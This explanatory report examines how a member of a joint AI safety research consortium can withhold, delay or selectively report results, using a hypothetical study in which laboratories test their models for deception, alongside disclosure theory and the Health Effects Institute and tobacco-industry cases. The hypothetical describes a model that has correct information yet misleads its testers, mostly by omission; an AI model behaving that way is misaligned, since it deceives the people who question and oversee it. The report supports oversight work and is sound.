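# Preventing one member from withholding or delaying results in joint AI safety research

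## What joint safety research is and how one member can hold it back

In joint AI safety research, two or more organisations study together how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. The organisations may be companies that build AI models (trained systems like the ones behind chatbots), universities, charities or government bodies. When they pool money, data, models or staff under agreed rules, they form a consortium, and each is a member. Members usually depend on one another. A company may own the only model worth testing, a funder may pay the researchers' salaries, and any member may have to approve a paper before it is published. One member can therefore stop or slow work that the others have paid for.

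### Why rivals pool safety work

Much safety work is the same at every laboratory, the field's term for a company that builds the most capable models. Each needs to know, for instance, whether its model would help a novice break into a computer network, and each can spend months building tests that a competitor already has. Felstead (2025), in the legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists less redundant work among the benefits of exchanging methods. He also expects joint testing to catch behaviour that one team would miss because of its blind spots, and shared computing power to let smaller laboratories run tests they could not otherwise afford.

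Joint research also gives researchers access they would otherwise lack. A laboratory's staff can examine unreleased versions of a model and the records of its training, while outsiders usually have only the finished product. A researcher therefore needs the cooperation of several companies to find out whether a worrying behaviour is peculiar to one company's model or common to all of them.

The harm from a failure may also reach people who had no part in building the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, therefore holds that companies and nations gain from sharing certain safety research even when they see themselves as competitors. Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a similar view in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which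 describes the risks as too large for any one state or company to manage alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and that it remains unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Even when members agree that sharing is good for everyone, it may not be good for each member at every moment. Felstead quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes competition on safety as a collective action problem, in which all would do better by cooperating but each believes that it gains by defecting. The same problem can arise inside a consortium. Suppose that each of three laboratories can spend 3 units on safety work which, once shared, is worth 2 units to every laboratory, including the one that did it. If all three contribute, each receives 6 and spends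 3, a gain of 3. A laboratory that holds back while the other two contribute receives 4 and spends nothing, a gain of 4. If all three hold back, none gains anything. This example leaves out reputation and the prospect of working together again, both of which favour sharing.

Caution, like self-interest, can lead a member to hold back results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that an exchange quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive position. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, and Felstead adds that the possibility of a case may deter a laboratory from joint work even when the worry has little legal basis.

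### Forms of joint work in AI today

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, also share information in confidence about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced models, under a March 2025 agreement described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

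Pooled grant funds pay outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which the same companies support, opened its first round of grants in April 2024 and announced further grantees in December 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Governments have linked their AI institutes in an international network that runs joint tests.

The largest AI laboratories are discussing closer cooperation. In September 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies plan to create a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic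 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and reports that it is modeled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. The body would write standards rather than run studies, but it could hardly write good ones without findings from each company.

### The basic terms in one example

In a hypothetical example, three laboratories, Arden, Brook and Calder, join a charity, the Dunmore Trust, to study deceptive behaviour in models. They count a model's behaviour as deceptive when it has the correct information but still gives the person questioning it a false picture. Each laboratory promises to provide its newest model for testing, along with the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Brook also provides four sets of 100 test situations, and Calder provides software that looks for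 signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The Trust pays for a small research team, which is due to publish after eighteen months.

The models, test situations and software are background, which means what a member owned before the joint work began and brings to it. Legal definitions of background vary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), which governs the research programme Horizon Europe, counts an item as background only if the member held it before joining and the members identified it in writing as needed for the project or for exploiting its results. *Model Consortium Agreement A* (2018), a British template for research partners to adapt, instead counts whatever one party provides to another for use in the project, other than results.

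The difference matters because AI models become outdated quickly. If Arden finishes a better model six months into the study, that model is not background under the European definition, because Arden did not hold it when it joined. Under the British definition, the model becomes background if Arden provides it, but only the project plan can oblige Arden to do so. Members who want the newest model throughout the study therefore have to put that requirement in writing.

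Results are the data, code, findings, methods and failed experiments that the joint work produces. The two texts define them similarly. The European definition covers any tangible or intangible effect of the project, whether or not the law can protect it as property. The British one covers all information that the parties identify or first put into writing or practice during the project. A test of Calder's software that finds nothing is a result under both definitions.

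An embargo is a period during which members may not release finished results, and the term does not imply misconduct. For example, Arden, Brook and Calder might agree to wait 60 days after the team finishes so that each can repair any weakness the paper would expose.

Capture means one member steers the questions, methods or reporting of joint work to serve its own interest. Suppose Arden's staff know that their model rarely states a falsehood but often misleads by leaving things out. If they persuade the team to count only false statements as deception, the team never produces the result that would damage Arden. The study can then make Arden look good even if the team shares all its data and publishes on time.

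Withholding, by contrast, means keeping back results, or the inputs needed to produce them, when the other members or the public were due to receive them. Much ordinary secrecy therefore doesn't count. Arden never promised to reveal how it trains its models, so its silence about that is not withholding. Nor is an embargo that ends when the members agreed it would.

### Five ways to hold work back

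A member can fail to supply a promised input, supply a worse one, delay publication, release only the favourable findings, or leave and take results with it.

**Never supplying the input.** Arden signs the agreement. Its lawyers then ask for another review of the security arrangements, and a product launch occupies the engineers who were meant to prepare access. A year later the team has tested only two of the three models, although Arden has never refused anything. Under *Model Consortium Agreement A*, each party has a firm duty to provide the background and resources that the project plan assigns to it. But the parties promise only "reasonable endeavours" to carry out the project according to that plan, so a late member can reply that it tried. A funder can hold back money in the same way. The template has optional wording that ends the project if an outside funder withdraws, so a charity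 in the Dunmore Trust's position may be able to stop the work altogether.

**Supplying a degraded model.** Arden might hand over last year's model, or limit the team to a few hundred questions a day. It might also provide the right model but remove its written reasoning. The team would then see a false answer but couldn't tell whether the model was mistaken or had the correct answer and gave another. Its paper would report weak evidence of deception, and a reader could easily take that as a good sign about the model, whereas a reader could see if the model were missing from the study.

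Whether an input is degraded depends on what the member promised. A company that promises its public model and delivers it has withheld nothing, even if the researchers would have learned more from an unreleased one. Felstead sees a possible shortfall in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic because it covered only public models, but by this standard it fell short only if the companies had promised more.

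**Delaying publication.** On day 55 of the 60-day embargo, Arden asks for another 60 days because its repair is not ready. Its staff then dispute the wording of the summary. By the time the paper appears, Arden has replaced the model, and its press office can truthfully call the findings out of date. Meanwhile, customers have bought the old model and officials have made decisions about it without the evidence. Because each request may have been reasonable when Arden made it, the other members find this kind of withholding hard to prove.

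Confidentiality terms can keep results secret for longer before an embargo even starts. *Model Consortium Agreement A* treats the results a party owns as its confidential information during the project, which the parties may extend by written agreement. Separate clauses in the template cover academic publication, so their wording determines how much outsiders learn before the project ends.

**Releasing only favourable findings.** In Brook's four sets of test situations, Arden's model deceives the tester 2, 3, 4 and 31 times, an overall rate of 40 in 400, or 10 per cent. Arden objects that the fourth set is unrealistic, and the team drops it to get the paper out. The paper then reports 9 in 300, or 3 per cent, and every figure in it is correct. Even if Arden's objection is sound, the team could publish the fourth set with the objection beside it.

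Selective reporting can mislead fellow members as well as readers. Under the British template, each party sends the project manager periodic reports summarising its results, so a party with an unwelcome result writes the summary of it. But the template also requires complete records of all results, countersigned by an employee outside the research team who understands the work. The fourth set would therefore be on file for anyone entitled to see it.

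A member can hold back joint research by leaving with the results. In month fourteen, Calder withdraws. Its staff had run the analysis on Calder's own machines, and it takes the software and the scores with it. The remaining members have thousands of raw answers from the models but no way to repeat the analysis.

Ownership partly determines what they may still use. In *Model Consortium Agreement A*, each party owns the results it creates and licenses the others to use them for the project and for any other purpose. Agreement D in the *Lambert toolkit*, a collection of model research agreements on the British government's website, has the same ownership terms but licenses the results only for the project, so a member that wants to exploit another's results must negotiate with the owner. Under either agreement, a member needs a copy of the results to make much use of its licence.

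### Other members, outside researchers and the public

The other members, researchers outside the consortium who could check or extend the work, and the general public may all be waiting for the results of the deception study. The European regulation distinguishes "access rights", which are rights to use background or results, from "dissemination", which is the public disclosure of results. OVGU, the university in Magdeburg, tells applicants that the conditions for access between members depend on whether a participant needs the material for its project tasks or to exploit its own results.

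A rule that secures release to one group may do nothing for the others, as the deception study shows:

| Rule in the agreement | Other members | Outside researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members share all results with each other at once | Receive the data, code and findings | Receive nothing | Receives nothing |
| Approved researchers may inspect the data in confidence | Gain nothing new | Can check the analysis | Learns only what those researchers may publish |
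| A paper must appear by a fixed date | May still lack the raw data | Can read the claims but not test them | Learns the main findings |

Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified in June 2026 that the Forum publishes some material on its website and shares information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats through a private channel. The channel can end withholding between the companies without informing anyone else. The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, is public. Anyone may comment on the draft until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

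Outside researchers can fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* includes plans to give the wider safety community tools that are "too sensitive to release publicly". The concern is information hazards, the field's term for true findings that could help someone cause serious harm. If Brook's fourth set contained a reliable method for making any model lie, the consortium might reasonably share it with vetted outsiders and publish only the deception rate. Arden could not use the same reason to keep the 31 failures out of the paper, since nobody could learn the method from the number alone.

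## Finding out who can block what, and who would gain from it

The organiser of a consortium can find most of the weak points before anyone signs by listing everything the study needs and who could refuse to provide it. The list should include approvals as well as materials, because a lawyer who never returns a draft can stop a study just as a missing model can. The table below lists these for the deception study by Arden, Brook, Calder and the Dunmore Trust. The replacement times are invented.

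| Input or approval | Who controls it | What could replace it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access: the newest model, with its written reasoning | Each laboratory, for its own model | The public version, with less of the reasoning | 2 weeks for the public version; nothing replaces the newest one |
| Raw data: the models' answers and the scores for them | The research team has the answers, Calder the scores | New scores from other detection software | 4 months |
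| Compute: machines for the analysis | Calder | Rented machines | 3 weeks |
| Money | The Dunmore Trust | Another charity, or payments from the laboratories | 6 months |
| Legal sign-off | Each member's lawyers | Nothing for that member, but the others can redraft the agreement without it | 2 months |
| Publication consent | Every member, if the agreement requires all to agree | A new agreement, which needs the same signatures | No limit |

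How much a replacement time matters depends on when the member refuses. If the Trust pulls out in month 2 of 18, a six-month search for money makes the study late, but if it pulls out in month 15, the researchers will probably have taken other jobs before the money arrives. Each required approval also makes delay more likely. If each of the four members independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing on time, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

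Some rows need splitting, because a member can grant part of an input and keep the rest. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, the company excluded some categories of information that it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models). A consortium that wanted to study how a model's design affects people's ability to monitor it would need to ask for that category by name.

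Giving outside researchers access does not give them permission to publish what they find, either. In a pilot, OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to assess its safety systems, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report of February 2026, draws on an unpublished supplement and on five passages missing from the public version, so the reviewers could check claims that their readers could not.

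The second column should name a person or an office, because Arden's safety researchers may promise the model in good faith when the decision belongs to its legal department. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post about unpublished work at the large laboratories, similarly predicts that commercial motives will influence legal, communications, strategy and leadership staff much more than safety researchers.

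The organiser can then ask what each controller would gain by refusing. Arden would gain from a delay if the paper showed that a model it was still selling deceives people. Calder might not want anyone to learn how often its software missed a deception, and the Trust might want to hold back a disappointing result if it had promised its donors a success. Losing compute is a small concern in this example, since the team could rent machines within three weeks. Arden is a much more serious one because it controls something the team can't replace and might profit from withholding it.

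### Evidence that laboratories keep safety research internal

Staff accounts show that laboratories leave some safety research unpublished, but the accounts differ on how much and why. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several from OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company leaves most of its safety work unpublished and should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company does publish most of its work relevant to existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, which Gao's statement did not cover.

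The accounts conflict more directly on internal pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao reported no such pressure, though he warned that an average colleague doing his work might disagree. A former policy researcher said publishing required a growing number of approvals, and found it harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, as mostly free to publish.

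Two Anthropic researchers gave the post's author more favourable accounts. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

That effort is one of several innocent explanations. A team that spends two months on a paper cannot spend them testing the next model. A small engineering improvement may seem too minor to write up, even if many of them together make a model safer. Early findings can cause a false alarm. Some results are information hazards, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already on sale. Another concern, specific to AI, is that a model trained on papers about deceptive models may become more likely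 to deceive. The post's author thinks lack of time and the small size of many advances probably explain most of the unpublished work, and is far less sure about commercial motives than about whether the work exists.

Looking at which findings go unpublished can help distinguish these explanations. Laboratories that lack time would probably hold back flattering and unflattering results alike, whereas those protecting sales would hold back mainly the unflattering ones. The test is imperfect because a serious weakness in a model is often both embarrassing and dangerous to publish, so a laboratory could withhold it for either reason. Nobody outside the laboratories can currently run the test, because it requires a list of the studies they ran.

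The Financial Times came closest to such evidence in an April 2025 report on Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the report, which described a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers obtain several approvals. Three former scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show where its Gemini model was weaker than rivals. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

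Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Self-protection therefore doesn't explain every case. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rather than to safety research specifically, but it still matters to a consortium. If Arden had a similar internal policy, its researchers might have to wait six months for clearance to publish a paper that the members had agreed to delay by only 60 days, so the organiser should ask about such policies before signing.

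Google was also late in keeping a promise that it and other companies made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reports that Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks later. The delay was short, but people were using the model throughout.

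Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied the motives of self-driving car makers in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewing twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 for 50 to 90 minutes each. All saw benefits in sharing crash and near-crash data. One complained that cars from many companies repeatedly collect the same data in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yet most were unwilling to make their own data public.

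Their main reason was that the data would reveal how a company works. Crash records show which events the company counts as dangerous, how it organises the data for its models and where those models fail. They may also raise questions about legal fault. Finding the few important events in vast amounts of recordings is also expensive, and one interviewee's company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Interviewees came to regard the resulting data as private property, though they accepted that road safety was a public good.

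Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy, the reason earlier studies discussed most, may be an excuse, because most interviewees already protected bystanders by blurring their faces. If a laboratory such as Arden cites privacy, the team can offer to remove personal details and see whether the laboratory still objects.

The study has clear limits for this purpose. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, heard mainly Western views and did not observe the companies at work. The companies had not promised anyone the data, so keeping it was not withholding in the sense used here. But a record of a model's deceptions, like a crash record, shows competitors where a product fails and how its maker looks for failures, so AI laboratories are probably reluctant to share such records too.

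In a more recent case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The three say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had warned colleagues about designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports OpenAI's reply that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The public record does not show which account is right. Either way, staff whom a laboratory lends to a joint study need written permission stating what they may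 share and with whom.

*NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (The A.V. Club) reports that Google DeepMind researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements want to discuss AI risks in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes growing frustration among employees in London. Outside safety research, Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI became "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, such as data on jobs that AI might replace.

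### When withholding pays

A member that could hold something back compares what it would gain now with what it might lose later. Let g be the one-time gain, such as the sales Arden keeps while its model's failures stay unpublished. Let b be the yearly value of staying in the consortium. The discount factor d is what one unit received next year is worth today, and it is lower if the member is impatient or doubts that the consortium will last. Let q be the chance that the member is caught, and F the deposit it would then forfeit.

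A member that shares can expect b in every later year. Today those payments are worth b·d + b·d² + b·d³ and so on, which adds up to b·d/(1−d). A member that withholds receives g at once. It keeps its future in the consortium with probability 1−q, and with probability q it loses both that future and the deposit. Its total is therefore g + (1−q)·b·d/(1−d) − q·F. This is larger than the value of sharing when

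g > q × (b·d/(1−d) + F).

Suppose that g is 10, b is 2, d is 0.9 and there is no deposit. Staying in is then worth 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18. If the chance of detection, q, is 0.5, the expected loss from withholding is 9, which is less than the gain of 10, so withholding is the better choice. If q is 0.6, the expected loss is 10.8 and sharing is better. With q still at 0.5, a deposit, F, of 2 raises the expected loss to 10, which equals the gain, and any larger deposit makes sharing better. A study register, a list of studies entered before they start, can raise q, and a holdback, money kept back until the results arrive, can serve as F.

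The result depends heavily on how long members expect the consortium to last. If d drops to 0.8, staying in is worth only 8, and a member gains by withholding even if it is certain to be caught. With a 0.5 chance of detection, the deposit would have to reach 12 to deter withholding. For a single study with no future collaboration at stake, it would have to be 20, twice the gain from withholding.

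The formula assumes that the other members will punish any breach they find, but the control table gives some reason to doubt this. Arden knows that expelling it would damage the study, because nothing can replace its newest model. So q has to be the chance that the others both notice the breach and act on it.

It also assumes that everyone knows g. When the members sign, nobody knows whether Arden's model will deceive the testers 3 times or 31. The temptation to withhold is greatest after the worst result, so a deposit large enough to deter a member from withholding an ordinary disappointing result may be too small for the finding that matters most.

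The formula ignores mistakes, which may hurt honest members. Sherwood News reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled two new models for all users after the American government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. A consortium testing those models would have lost them even though Anthropic had not chosen to withhold them. Suppose a member that always shares has a 0.1 chance each year of being wrongly expelled and losing a deposit of 2. Its expected loss that year is 0.1 × (18 + 2), or 2, which is the value of a year's membership. Careful members might then refuse to join.

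Finally, the formula counts only the member's own gains and losses. It leaves out harm to customers who rely on a deceptive model, except where that harm damages the member's reputation.

### Why silence does not always give a member away

In theory, a member should find it hard to hide bad results by saying nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981, in papers about sellers who know more than their buyers. The argument assumes that the seller has the information and the buyers know this, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers can check whatever the seller discloses, so the seller can keep quiet but cannot lie.

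Suppose 100 laboratories have tested their models for deception, and equal groups of 20 found rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If none published, readers would assume that each laboratory had the average rate, 20 per cent. Laboratories at 0 and 10 per cent would therefore publish to show that they are better. Readers would then assume an average of 30 per cent for the silent laboratories, so those at 20 would publish too. That would raise the average to 35, and those at 30 would publish. Readers could then infer that any laboratory still silent had a rate of 40 per cent.

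The argument fails when readers don't know whether a result exists. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, for managers who may or may not have news about their company. In a changed version of the example, only 50 of the 100 laboratories have run the test, 10 at each rate, and readers cannot tell which. If the laboratories at 30 and 40 per cent keep quiet, readers cannot distinguish them from the 50 that have nothing to publish, whose models average 20 per cent. The average for all 70 silent laboratories is about 24 per cent, so a laboratory at 30 per cent looks better by staying silent, while one at 20 per cent still prefers to publish. The process stops there, with the two worst groups concealed.

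Readers can recover much of this information by learning who has run the test. If 90 of the laboratories have run it, 18 at each rate, those at 30 per cent no longer gain from staying silent. If they did so along with those at 40, the average rate among silent laboratories would be about 32 per cent, so they would do better to publish. Only the laboratories at 40 per cent would still gain from silence.

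In the deception study, the other members know that Arden's model was tested, so they can draw conclusions if Arden refuses to release the scores. The public may not know that the study exists. The members can help the public draw conclusions too by announcing at the start which models they will test and when they expect to finish. Silence will still be ambiguous where a member might have a good reason for it, such as an information hazard, or where publication would give a rival useful knowledge.

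In *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (1992), Sudipto Bhattacharya, Jacob Glazer and David Sappington modeled rival firms that bring private knowledge to a joint venture, decide whether to share it, and then choose how much research to do. Sharing helps the venture but can also strengthen a competitor. They identified conditions under which licensing fees lead firms to share fully and still do an efficient amount of research.

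A fee can help when a member would otherwise lose by sharing. Suppose Calder knows how to make its detection software far more accurate. The knowledge is worth 5 each to Arden and Brook, but Calder would lose an advantage worth 6 by sharing it. Without payment, Calder will keep the knowledge to itself. If Arden and Brook each pay Calder 3.5, Calder gains 1 overall and they each gain 1.5.

A fee of this kind suits methods and tools that other members want to use, but it is much less effective at getting an embarrassing result published. Arden's customers would benefit most from learning about its 31 failures, but they are not members and so could not pay Arden to publish them.

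## Choosing who runs the work and holds the results

Whether the public learns of Arden's 31 failures depends on who holds the scores and who must consent to publication. The members largely settle both when they decide who will run the study. They can rely on a contract among themselves, form an association, pay an independent institute, or ask a public body to host the study.

### Four ways to run the study

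Arden, Brook, Calder and the Dunmore Trust can run the work under a contract without creating a new organisation. Their representatives meet as a committee to choose the studies, and each member keeps the data its own staff produce. Work can start soon after they sign because nobody has to register a company or hire a director. But everyone who votes on a paper works for an organisation that the paper might embarrass. If Calder holds the only copy of the scores, it can also delay the paper without a vote, by not sharing them.

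An association is a separate legal body with its own staff and a board that the members control. The staff can keep a central copy of the data and chase late contributions, which helps when a laboratory's representative changes jobs. But they still answer to the members. Even if Arden has only one vote in four, it can threaten to leave and stop its annual payment. A director worried about next year's salaries may then soften a paper's findings before the board sees them.

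The members can fund an independent institute where outsiders choose the studies and decide when to publish. The institute also keeps the data, so a member that leaves cannot take the only copy. The laboratories give up more control under this design, and their lawyers will probably take longer to negotiate what to hand over. The institute also has to find people who understand the newest models but don't work for the laboratories or hope to, which may be difficult in such a small field.

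A public body, such as a national AI institute, can pay its staff without the laboratories' money. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes have technical expertise, a mandate to work internationally and the power to bring the parties together. The paper is about writing standards, but a host for joint research would need the same strengths. However, laboratories may be less open with a government than with each other if they fear it will use the findings against them.

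A government can also stop work for its own reasons. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to report on how to assess the combined effects of pollution and other threats to health. NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA’s Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026) announces a freedom of information request by groups that wanted to know why the EPA had ended the contract, which they say it did without public notice or explanation. Although this account comes from the agency's critics, it suggests that members who choose a public host should agree in advance who receives the data and may finish the study if the government withdraws.

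| Design | Who picks the studies | Who holds the data | Who can stop publication | Cost in speed and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract among members | The members' representatives | Each member holds its own | Any member, if the contract requires everyone's consent | Quick to start but slow when members disagree; outsiders see little |
| Association | A board of members | The association's staff | One member or several, depending on the voting rule | Slower to start; outsiders see what the board releases |
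| Independent institute | Scientists from outside the members | The institute | The institute's board | Slowest to set up; members may contribute less, but outsiders can see more |
| Public host | Officials, or scientists they appoint | The public body | Officials or ministers | Depends on budgets and security rules; a change of government may end the work |

These are the usual arrangements, but there are exceptions. A contract can give outsiders the final decision on publication, and an institute's rules can give every funder a veto, so the organiser needs to read the contract or rules whatever the body is called.

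### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is an American non-profit that studies how air pollution affects health. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a 2022 presentation by Greenbaum, then HEI's president, describes its origins and rules. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and each side produced research to defend its own position. Over the next two years, the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better arrangement, and HEI opened in 1980.

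HEI gets its core funding in balanced amounts from the EPA and the worldwide motor industry. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 24 vehicle and engine makers among the funders. It calculated that the EPA got two dollars of research for every federal dollar spent.

The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on who sits on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee chooses studies by competition, and the Review Committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with the results. HEI's *About HEI* describes the two committees as independent of each other and of the sponsors. This separation is useful because scientists who chose a study and followed it for years may not want to admit that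 it went wrong.

HEI later used the same structure for research on oil and gas development. At its affiliate HEI Energy, one committee selects and oversees studies and another judges the final reports. According to Health Effects Institute's *The Initial Energy Research Committee* (2018), members of the selecting committee needed recognised expertise and a record of impartial work, and had to be independent of the sponsors and free of significant conflicts of interest.

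The sponsors influence which subjects HEI studies by commenting on its research plan, which HEI renews every five years along with its funding. But Greenbaum says they play no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing individual studies. In the deception study, Arden could therefore argue for more work on false statements when the institute wrote its plan, but couldn't choose the team or tell it what to count as deception.

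HEI's researchers may publish in journals, but they must also write a final report covering every analysis they performed, whether the findings were positive or negative. HEI has access to all underlying data, so it can check whether the report is complete. Under these rules, Brook's fourth set of test situations would appear in the final report even if the journal article left it out. The Review Committee could discuss Arden's complaint that the set was unrealistic, and readers could judge the complaint for themselves.

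HEI faced a severe test when it reanalyzed two studies linking fine particles in the air to earlier death. Harvard researchers had followed people in six American cities for one study, and another team had used American Cancer Society data for the other. The EPA relied on both when it tightened its limits on particles in 1997. Critics in industry wanted to check the data, which included confidential information about the participants. Greenbaum says the EPA, industry and Congress all called for the reanalysis, and that HEI's team had access to all the data.

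The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, reported in 2000 that it had closely reproduced the original results. The Harvard researchers had estimated that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted of the six cities than in the least polluted, and Krewski's team estimated 28 per cent. It also found complications, including a stronger link between particles and death among people with less education. HEI had published results that supported tighter rules on pollution, some of which came from its industrial sponsors' products.

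The reanalysis is good evidence that HEI could publish unwelcome findings, though it's only one case, and both sides wanted an answer. The argument over access continued, and members of Congress were still demanding the data more than a decade later. For an AI consortium, the reanalysis shows how an independent team can check a claim without making every record public. Such a team could examine the written reasoning of Arden's model and report the deception rate, even if Arden had good grounds for keeping the reasoning confidential.

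### Criticisms of the Health Effects Institute

HEI's early work was slow. When GAO reviewed it six years after it opened, HEI had completed four of 49 projects and would probably report on 28 more by late 1986. An eighteen-month study of AI models is too short to allow for such a slow start. Arden and the others would do better to hire an existing institute than to found one for a single study, unless they expected to work together for many years.

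Distance from the sponsors can also make research less useful to them. The EPA told GAO that at least 44 per cent of HEI's research was highly relevant to current regulation and policy, so more than half may not have been. GAO recommended that the EPA and HEI talk more openly to find more projects that both considered relevant. Too much discussion could let a sponsor steer the research, but scientists who never speak to the AI laboratories may spend a year testing a behaviour that the newest models no longer show.

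GAO's review was favourable overall. Officials from both the EPA and industry considered the work credible and objective, which carries some weight because they had often disagreed. But HEI had finished few projects by then, so GAO could not tell how well the arrangement would hold up after a long series of unwelcome results.

Much of what is publicly said about HEI's independence also comes from HEI. It says it has funded more than 390 projects and published more than 275 comprehensive reports. Some projects are unfinished and one report may cover several, so the difference does not prove that any results are missing. A public list matching every project to its report would let outsiders check whether HEI keeps its promise to publish everything.

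HEI also avoids recommending policies. According to Greenbaum, its board worries that people would otherwise read later results as support for a position it had already taken. An institute following this rule could report that Arden's model deceived the tester 31 times in a set of 100, but it could not urge Arden to withdraw the model. Greenbaum admits that HEI would fail if nobody used its work to make better decisions, so a consortium that copies the rule needs someone else to act on the findings.

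Finally, a body with two main funders can lose half its income when one leaves. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development among its supporters in *HEI Sponsors*. Environmental Health News' *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science* reports that the EPA has begun to dissolve that 1,500-person office. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* describes university projects that lost EPA grants partway through, including a study of heat, air pollution and children's health. Neither report shows that HEI lost money, but its committees could not protect it from such a cut.

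### How the Council for Tobacco Research differed

American tobacco companies also funded research through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they founded in 1954 and renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. They promised the public research on smoking and health, and a Scientific Advisory Board of respected outside scientists judged ordinary grant applications. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a civil racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the Council to help maintain a false controversy over whether smoking causes disease.

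Kessler's findings describe "special projects" that industry lawyers chose, without scientific review by the advisory board, to produce research and expert witnesses that would help the companies in court and with politicians. Because the money came through the Council, readers could easily assume that its scientists had approved the work. Kessler also found that much of the Council's ordinary research avoided the central question of whether smoking harms health. This was capture, because a researcher could publish every result of such a project without finding anything that would hurt cigarette sales.

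| Feature | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A regulator and the companies it regulates | Tobacco companies |
| Who chose the studies | A committee that sponsors do not appoint | Outside scientists for ordinary grants; industry lawyers for special projects |
| Who reviewed finished work | A separate committee, which publishes its comments | No comparable committee for every study |
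| What had to appear | All results, positive and negative | No comparable duty to publish everything |

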